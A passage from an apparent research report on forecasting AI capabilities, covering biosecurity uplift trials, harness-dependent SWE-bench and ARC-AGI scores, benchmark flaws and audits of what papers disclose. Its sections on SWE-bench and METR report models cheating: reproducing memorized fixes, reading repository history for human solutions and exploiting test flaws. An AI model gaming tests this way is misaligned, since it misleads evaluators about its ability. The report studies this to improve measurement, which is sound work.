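In an earlier study, forecasters made the opposite mistake about test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

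Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, which created the test, then found that o3 had done it by April 2025.

Forecasters expected success on the test at least five years later than it came, but they expected too much from the models in the laboratory. They probably misjudged how far success on the test carries over to laboratory work, since a general tendency to overrate or underrate AI would not produce both errors.

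Taken literally, the experts' answers mean that the risk estimate should have risen fivefold in April 2025. Later that year, the Institute surveyed its 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial, and their median risk estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that people find a test result less alarming once it has happened than when they imagined it in advance. Forecasters should be careful with estimates of the form "if models reach this score, the risk will be that high".

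Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a future trial found a large effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%, a little over twice the original. If half of the novices succeeded with models, it would be 1.3%. The first result would be a fivefold uplift in actual laboratory work, yet it raised the estimate by less than the written test had in the earlier study. The laboratory result is more direct evidence about novices, so its smaller effect is odd,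 unless the forecasters feared that people who already had some skill would get expert-level advice.

The risk from an AI capability also depends on safeguards. In the earlier study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A precautionary flag brings some of these protections. A forecaster who raises her estimate of a model's capability after a flag should therefore raise her estimate of harm by less than she would without those protections, and may even have reason to lower it if she already thought the capability likely.

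### Similar models on computer-based tasks

A forecaster could also make the reverse error and conclude from the trial that mid-2025 models could do little to help a novice. A study of tasks done entirely on a computer found a much larger effect with many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models did better than experts without them.

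The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. In principle, a novice could at least match a model by copying its answers, so those who scored lower must have asked poor questions, left out information the model needed, or rejected good advice. In the earlier notation, the user is part of the test set-up *e*, and an unskilled user widens the elicitation gap just as a weak harness does.

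Hindustan Times reported that novices using models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. This gap of about 30 points overstates how much novices lose by using models poorly, because the latest models were probably better than the ones the novices had.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, worked on the written tests, and each alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer coding tasks. Everyone knew whether they had access to AI, and a few found some of the questions online. The 4.16 figure is therefore rough, although the effect is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

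The 4.16 figure measures how much models help people answer questions, so using it as an estimate of laboratory uplift would also be a mistake. The trial's 1.42 measures how much they help people complete physical tasks. A forecaster interested in weapons has to consider both kinds of work, because the slower of the two will limit what a novice can do.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory transcripts

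When the trial's results came out, some readers concluded that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If so, better models might make little difference. Others thought that the models of 2025 had not been good enough, which leads to a very different forecast.

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND published evidence for the second explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which people had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection before doing any practical work. Choosing the pieces only requires analysing information, so a good model should have been able to help.

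In the original analysis, 56 participants with access to models had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect pieces and then used the incorrect ones. Others chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

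Practical skill was still an obstacle, but bad plans stopped more people. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Another 17, more than half of those with a workable plan, failed at the bench. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

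The participants' habits fit this account. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of participants given AI models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Yet people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More use of the same models would therefore probably not have changed the result much.

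Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written prompts better. If a better model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The success rate would then have been 32% in the group with models, compared with 18% in the group with only the internet, an uplift factor of about 1.8.

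The true figure could well be lower. The 29 people with a workable plan may have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case the others would have failed more often in the laboratory. The recount explains why people with models failed, but not why they did no better than the internet group, whose members had to choose from the same collection. Better advice in a transcript is still a proxy for laboratory results, because nobody in the reanalysis used a 2026 model to do laboratory work.

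### What the null result can estimate

Active Site's trial had a null result, meaning it found no clear difference between groups. The result is an estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped beginners who had four hours of training in using them and eight weeks to do the work. A forecaster interested in other models, users, training or time limits has to adjust for the differences.

If she wants to know the most those models could do, she mainly needs to adjust for the users. Righetti wrote that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it. That skill can improve while the model stays the same, because people learn and other companies build tools around the model. Barnett and Thiergart's standard, that testers should do better than the attackers would, is also hard to meet with an average over beginners, because an attack requires only one capable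 group, and its members could spend much longer than eight weeks learning to use the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

Other conditions made the tasks easier than a real attempt. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants attempt the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Righetti concludes that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The null result is therefore a lower bound on how much the models could help skilled users, but not on the danger they pose.

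The result also goes out of date quickly. Developers released four leading models while the trial was running, and Active Site published its results six months after it ended. By the time of the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, the trial was more than 14 months old. At the rate used in the earlier examples, one doubling every four months, general capability would have doubled between three and four times in that period, although nobody knows how that translates into help with lab work.

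Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using simpler tests for the models released in between. He puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, less than the cost of creating one leading biology benchmark. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular molecule. This pilot also studied an earlier reasoning model, and it was too small to settle the question.

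After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. The 7% forecast is almost the same as the rate the internet group achieved without AI. It is also below 8.7%, the rate for 2025 models implied by Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of a 1.32-fold uplift on the core tasks.

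The forecasters may therefore have gone from expecting too much of the models to expecting too little, because they treated a weak and uncertain result as a precise measurement. The reanalysis, which came after these forecasts, gives a reason to expect more from newer models. Active Site intends to repeat the study, but if the groups are the same size, 7% of a group would be only five people. It would need more participants to distinguish the 7% forecast from a modest improvement.

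## The same models scored under weaker and stronger test conditions

Running a coding benchmark on the same AI model in two different harnesses can cost little more than a thousand dollars, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's laboratory trial. Benchmarks are therefore a practical way to see how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the test conditions. One group made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation on the same benchmark, and enough time has passed to grade both.

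### Two forecasts for one benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts how well the best models would do on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and must change the code to pass tests the model cannot see.

The forecasting method has two steps. It starts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, which gives each model an Elo rating like a chess player's. Pimpale and colleagues drew a straight line through the ratings of the best models at each date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

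rating = *a* × date + *b*

score = logistic(*c* × rating + *d*),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), which keeps the score between 0 and 1. To forecast a future score, they read the expected rating off the line and converted it with the curve.

When fitted to early models and used to predict later ones, the method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. This check covered 38 older models and six other benchmarks. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the check shows little about how well the method would predict scores a year ahead.

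Pimpale and colleagues got scores under weak elicitation by running 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each attempt ended after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in this harness and 62.2% in the best public harness. The weak-elicitation forecast used only scores from the simple harness, while the strong-elicitation forecast also used scores from public leaderboards.

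The forecast for January 2026 was 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. The best models were expected to reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation, but not until January 2028 with weak elicitation. Someone who took the weak-elicitation results as a fair measure of the models would therefore have expected the same performance 22 months later.

### How the forecasts did

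| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February |
| Best reported score, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% by February |
| 90% in a simple harness | January 2028 | By September 2026 |
| 90% as the best reported score | March 2026 | April 2026 |

The weak-elicitation forecast was much too low. Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the benchmark's team had run current models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and the tenth model scored 70%. The forecast's curve does not reach 76.8% until about January 2027. By July 2025, the SWE-bench team had already passed 54%, scoring 65% with a 100-line version of the harness.

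The predicted date for reaching 90% was at least 16 months too late. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard listed ten models above 90%, led by Claude Opus 5 with 97%. The leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent for nearly all models.

The strong-elicitation forecast did far better. The best score by late February was 80.9%, six points below the forecast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives the model's score as 93.9%. The card appeared about a month after the forecast date, well inside the 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported the score itself, and R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) cautions that nobody had independently verified the company's figures.

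The date was partly luck. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February, then jumped 13 points in less than two months. A forecaster who extended the pace of those six months along an S-curve would have expected 90% in about March 2027.

Pimpale and colleagues had in effect forecast that the elicitation gap would grow. The predicted growth is clearest in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which their S-curve becomes a straight line. The gap between the two harnesses was 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap between the two forecasts for January 2026 was 1.7. The actual gap shrank to 0.3, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 75.6% in the benchmark team's simple harness and 80.8% in its developer's report.

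One likely reason is that developers trained newer models to work through a command line, so a simple harness held them back less. Many of the 2026 runs also used more computing power through a "high reasoning" setting, in which the model thinks at length before it acts. The original simple harness used no such methods, so a strict test of the 54% forecast would have to switch this reasoning off, and the forecast would then look less wrong. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that extra computing during a task might make even their high forecast too low.

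They also forecast scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, of 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong. They thought the gap was smaller there because far fewer people had tried to get high scores. A small gap between two published scores can therefore mean that little effort has gone into raising them, so it isn't proof that the tests measured the model's full ability.

### Scores above what the benchmark should allow

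The 90% milestone means less than it seemed to in 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, such as tests that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

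About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If a model could not solve any of them without cheating, however skilled it was, its highest possible honest score would be about 84%. The 80.9% score from February 2026 was already close to that limit, and the 87% forecast was above it.

Later models still passed flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. OpenAI described these as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable by a good guess. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and a memorized fix includes the function name.

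In one example from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included knowledge of release notes from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth about six points, which is more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's scores with a simple harness and with its developer's own harness.

The strong-elicitation forecast therefore predicted scores well. It is much harder to tell whether the models by then had the programming ability that people in 2025 would have inferred from a score of 90%.

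### More pairs of scores

Other comparisons show that a more elaborate harness usually helps, but the gains vary widely. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a harness in which the model writes its own tools as it works. This harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about two points on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a plain command line with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and finds that OpenAI's models score up to 25 points higher with Codex. Vals AI made a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified and found that the simpler harness scored higher.

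| Model | Benchmark | Simpler harness | More elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 43.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 85.8% |

GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, scored higher in Codex than the full GPT-5.4 did with a plain command line. A forecaster who compared only those two scores would conclude that the smaller model was the better programmer.

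The last two rows do not fit the usual assumption that a model performs best in its own company's product. One explanation is that the products stopped working on problems sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged $0.67 and a little over two minutes per problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but $1.92 and more than nine minutes in the simple harness. A company that sells a coding tool has reason to make it fast and cheap, which can lower its benchmark score by a few points.

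Outside testers sometimes get higher scores than the developer reports. The Center for AI Safety measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7% on SWE-bench Pro with a plain command line, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

The most extreme case is probably a broken test. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a small subset of the benchmark, lists a run in which o3 scored 0% at a cost of $586. OpenAI's audit implies that o3 could reliably solve most of the 362 problems the company did not need to examine. The difference between the two problem sets can hardly explain a zero. A forecaster who entered the zero as an unbiased measurement would have placed o3 behind models released a year earlier.

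### Which score answers which question

To find out how fast models are improving, a forecaster needs scores from a harness that stays the same, but to find out what a model can do, she needs the highest valid score from any harness.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show how much a model's score can depend on the test conditions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare developers' models. It scored 99.9% in a second harness with OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

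The standard-harness score of 62.7% is the right one for a chart of progress over time. Plotting 99.9% after older models' standard-harness scores would credit Astra with 37 points that came from the harness, and the older models might also have gained from software designed for them. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's tools. It indicates little about how much Astra could still improve at such puzzles, because it is already close to the test's maximum.

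Scoring rules can matter as much as harnesses. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that differ in how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

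The lowest and highest figures come from a single set of attempts by one model, but they are more than four and a half doublings apart. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals more than 18 months of progress.

An employer should start from 11.3 hours when estimating how long a task the model can complete without cheating. This figure probably understates the model's skill a little, since the model might have completed some tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. The highest figure is a better guide to how often the model will get past automated checks by any means, but it is a poor estimate of useful work. Neither of the higher figures is precise, because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

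Converting ordinary benchmark scores into time horizons can create similar uncertainty. In the online discussion of the Mythos card, one participant converted SWE-bench Verified scores using the time programmers had needed for each problem. The rise from 80.8% to 93.9% moved the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours, or about ten months of progress. The participant had never published the method because nobody knew the highest score the benchmark allowed. The estimate is also doubtful because, according to Vals AI's breakdown, only three of the 500 problems would take a person more than four hours.

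### Computing budgets

A model that fails a task within its token budget may succeed with a larger one. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. Because all three changed at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger token budget.

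Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser attack. A test that stopped after an hour would probably have recorded a failure, and a forecaster could not have told from that result how much more time the model needed.

Few benchmarks could afford such attempts on every problem. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which it cost about $20,000 for Anthropic's models to build a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $1.29 per problem on Vals AI's leaderboard. A benchmark with 500 problems would cost about $10 million at the compiler's price.

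Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. To find the best a model can do, evaluators can run a few expensive attempts and let a person remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. In their experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, which came after the agent could no longer locate some credentials it had stored.

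Money is only a rough measure of elicitation effort, though. The app experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building the app and the rest to repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

A forecaster also can't infer from a single success when the ability will become common. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given amount of money or number of attempts where possible. If an agent succeeds once in 20 attempts at $1,000 each, a well-funded attacker can already use it for about $20,000 per success, but it is too unreliable for a business that needs it to work every time.

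### Combined measures and changes along a trend

Forecasters often turn to measures that combine many benchmarks, in the hope that the peculiarities of each test will average out. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe its method, which gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

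score(*m*, *b*) = logistic(α_*b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*)).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

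The equation has no term for the harness. Suppose a better harness adds *h* to every model's log-odds on one benchmark. The fit lowers the benchmark's difficulty, *D*, by *h*/α and leaves the capability estimates unchanged. But if only newer models get the better harness, the fit will attribute at least part of the gain to capability. With ten equally weighted benchmarks of the same slope, a better harness on one would raise a newer model's estimated capability by up to about a tenth of *h*/α. If harnesses improved by *h* on all ten, the estimate would rise by the full *h*/α.

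Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally do not use the same harness for every model. Epoch AI's own tests are more consistent, but an upgrade in February 2026 changed one of them. Epoch AI sensibly reran key models and showed only the new results on its default chart. The SWE-bench team also warns that results from the first and second versions of its simple harness may not be comparable.

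Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. That brings the index closer to what models can do at their best, but it gives models with more test results more chances at a lucky score. If five results for the same model differ only by random error, the highest will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high.

For benchmarks with known errors, Epoch AI rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The first version of the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. Applying the same correction to SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's ceiling of 84%, would give Claude Opus 5 a score of about 116%, which shows that the correction works badly when models pass flawed tests.

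Small changes in test conditions can add up over a long forecast. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year. By their conversion from capability to time horizon, this doubles the time horizon roughly every four months. If better harnesses accounted for one of those doublings each year, improvements in the models themselves would double it only about every six months.

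Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. If harnesses had contributed a doubling a year to the trend and then stopped improving, the forecast would fall by three doublings, to about two weeks, which is below the interval. The interval reflects the scatter around the trend line, not the chance that the line measures the wrong thing.

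Better harnesses may also explain part of the evidence that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. To explain all of this increase, harnesses would have had to start adding about 1.8 doublings a year, which seems too much because many of the benchmarks are simple question sets with little for a harness to improve. The detection method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated cases that had none, so they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

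### Expert forecasts of benchmark scores

Someone who predicts a future benchmark score has to predict future harnesses as well as future models. This may be one reason experts' forecasts have often been too low. For example, experts forecast 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, and models reached 33%. The comparison is loose because the benchmark's problems change over time, so the forecast and the result may cover different problems.

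That miss was 1.1 in log-odds, slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in two harnesses. An expert who judged the models' progress correctly but assumed test conditions would stay the same could, in principle, be wrong by that much.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and colleagues found that a straight trend line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's AI progress too, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models. They chose that date because it was the worst possible one for the method, so the result is not typical.

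However, the strong-elicitation forecast of 87% was too high, and so were most forecasts for Active Site's trial. Raising every forecast to correct for past underestimates would have made both errors worse.

### When scores are too high

A score can also overstate a model's ability, and a forecaster has to work out for each test whether this outweighs the elicitation gap.

Leaked problems are the clearest cause. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's text and solution word for word when given only the problem's identification number and asked for both. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete original fix.

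A model can also find the answer during the test. The Center for AI Safety discusses how models with an open command line can exploit the network and the project's recorded history, which may contain the human solution. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history. A harness that gives a model more freedom can therefore raise its score without drawing out more of its programming ability, so the higher of two scores does not always reflect better elicitation.

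Training on similar tasks is harder to detect because the model may not have seen any of the actual problems. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough for an automatic benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. The same software platforms are now used for both benchmarking and training. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that its index will overestimate some models whose developers optimise them for benchmarks.

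Work that passes a test may also fall short of what the job requires. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed code changes that models had written. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmark scores as one piece of evidence among several.

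Partial credit can also make a model look more broadly capable than it is. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, a score of 1 matches the expert baseline, and the highest achievable average is about 1.67. A model could therefore average 1 by getting the highest possible scores on 60% of the tasks and zero on the rest. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach an average of 1 around December 2026, but such a model might still be unable to replace an expert on tasks outside its strengths.

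The same benchmark can understate models' ability at one time and overstate it later. In early 2025, a 33% score on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness understated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programming ability, since a better harness nearly doubled the score. By September 2026, a 97% score in a simple harness was more likely to overstate a model's ability, because leaks and flawed tests had become larger problems than weak elicitation. A forecaster who applied the same upward correction to both scores would have made the second estimate less accurate.

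### How much of the gap is left

AI safety researchers disagree about how much ability current tests still miss. Some think that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, already provides most of the gains that once required clever harnesses. If so, tests should miss little of a model's ability on the tasks used in training, at least at the computing budget used in training. These researchers accept that models may still underperform on messier work, but think performance on the trained tasks gives a rough limit on how much better they could do. They also think that spending far more computing power on each task might give current models the abilities of models from six to 12 months later, but would be too expensive for most purposes.

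Others reply that nobody can put an upper limit on what current models could do. Developers replace a leading model after a few months, long before anyone has tried every way of using it. Elicitation also includes methods that do not exist yet. Before late 2024 the public had no reasoning models, and few people could have predicted how much ability reasoning training would bring out. On this view, a team that worked for years on one of today's models might get it to automate most AI research, and existing tests can't rule this out.

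The coding results mostly support the first view. The gap on SWE-bench Verified fell from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about five for Claude Opus 4.6, and the product harnesses did worse than the simple one for two later models. These newer results make it hard to maintain Epoch AI's 2025 claim that the harness determined a score on this benchmark as much as the model's ability. Coding is a favourable case for the first view, though, because developers train heavily on it and models are now close to the benchmark's limit, where any gap looks small.

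The gap is still wide elsewhere. Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, and GPT-5.4 nano gained 15 on SWE-bench Pro. Both models came after years of rapid growth in reinforcement learning. These gains don't prove the second view either, since they came from existing software and don't show what years of further work would produce.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A forecast of the next year's scores depends on the gap that ordinary users and developers will close in that time, and the coding results suggest that this gap can be small where developers have trained models intensively. The second view matters more to a government that is considering a halt to training new models and wants to know how capable the existing ones could still become. Researchers could get some evidence on this by taking a model from two years ago and seeing how far current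 methods raise its scores without retraining it from scratch, though the result would only raise the lower bound on what the model could do.

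## Audits of what papers and model reports disclose about their tests

To correct a score for weak elicitation, a forecaster has to know how the testers got it. Often she can't tell from a publication whether a score came from a single attempt in a simple harness or from the best of many attempts with the best tools. Several research groups have audited academic papers, developers' safety reports and public benchmark scores to see how much of this information they include.

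### Academic papers in five applied fields

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 English-language papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or well-known products such as ChatGPT. A paper qualified if it tested a named, released model on an applied task and reported a numerical result.

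The AI model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts and accepted 18,574 papers. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that were available as machine-readable files. Gringras and Salahshoor coded a sample by hand to check its work. Many of the accepted papers belonged to none of the five fields, but the main figures include them.

To measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150:

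gap = index of the best model available on the test date − index of the best model in the paper.

Most papers omitted the test date. In those cases, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers they could score. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind. The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year. (The paper's abstract has higher figures, 10.85 and 5.53, apparently from an earlier version.)

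The growth of the gap matters more to a forecaster than its size. If the best models gained 12.5 points a year and the gap grew by about four, the tested models gained only about two-thirds as much. A forecaster who built a trend from these papers would then estimate a doubling time of about six months when the true one was four. The statistical section describes the same growing gap, but here it comes from the choice of models, not from weak elicitation.

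The size of the gap depends heavily on what Gringras and Salahshoor assumed about missing information. The table gives their median under different assumptions, converted to months at 12.5 points a year.

| Assumption | Median gap (points) | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tests took place on the publication date | 14.84 | 14 |
| Tests took place 180 days earlier (main analysis) | 10.45 | 10 |
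| Tests took place a year earlier | 3.83 | 4 |
| Only papers that state a test date | 3.52 | 3 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model then available in the product | 2.21 | 2 |

The gap for the 746 papers with a stated date is only a third as large as the main estimate. Researchers who stated a date may have been more careful and chosen newer models. Alternatively, 180 days may be too short, in which case the main analysis compares many papers with models that did not exist at the time of testing. The last row shows how much the result can depend on how a model name is interpreted. More than 2,600 papers mention "ChatGPT" without a version, and the main analysis treats this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model.

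The gap is positive under every assumption, so the literature lags behind the best models. But the ten-month figure is much less certain than its narrow statistical interval (10.31 to 10.45 points) suggests, because that interval excludes uncertainty about dates and names.

### Missing test conditions in the papers

Among the full texts, 71.9% described how the researchers prompted the model, but only 18.4% stated when they ran the test. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% stated whether it had access to them. In total, 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.6% of 2023 papers to 3.0% of 2026 papers.

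Abstracts are even less informative. Only 2.2% of the relevant ones stated the reasoning mode, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% drew a conclusion about AI in general instead of the model tested. When a policy adviser reads that "AI struggles with legal reasoning", the result may come from one old model tested with its reasoning switched off.

Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between what AI can do now, which is what readers want to know, and what the papers report, which is how an older, cheaper or less well-elicited model performed some time ago. The gap has three parts: the age of the model, the choice of a weaker model when its developer already offered a better one, and test conditions that the paper doesn't state.

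Unlike an ordinary elicitation gap, the publication elicitation gap also includes differences between models. The 10.45 points measure only those differences, so a forecaster could not correct for weak elicitation by adding them to a model's score.

To illustrate how weak conditions could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor reduce an 80.8% score on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9% in nine steps. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because they estimated six of the steps from other comparisons, and the three they took from actual benchmark results also involved a change of model.

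The audit has other limits. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. They had full texts for only a quarter of the accepted papers, and those came disproportionately from medicine and education. The two human coders agreed on a paper's main model less often than the study plan required. The plan required a pause in that case, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not pause the study. They later switched to a fixed rule for choosing the model.

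Disclosure is also weak evidence of quality, because a paper that fully describes a poor prompt gets credit for describing it. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so they can't say whether a better model or better elicitation would have changed a paper's conclusion.

### Developers' chemical and biological test reports

Developers usually test their newest models, so the model's age is less of a problem in system cards, but the test conditions can be just as hard to find. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits and proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It is intended partly to help outsiders forecast dangerous capabilities. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and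 the statistical uncertainty. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can still meet all of them.

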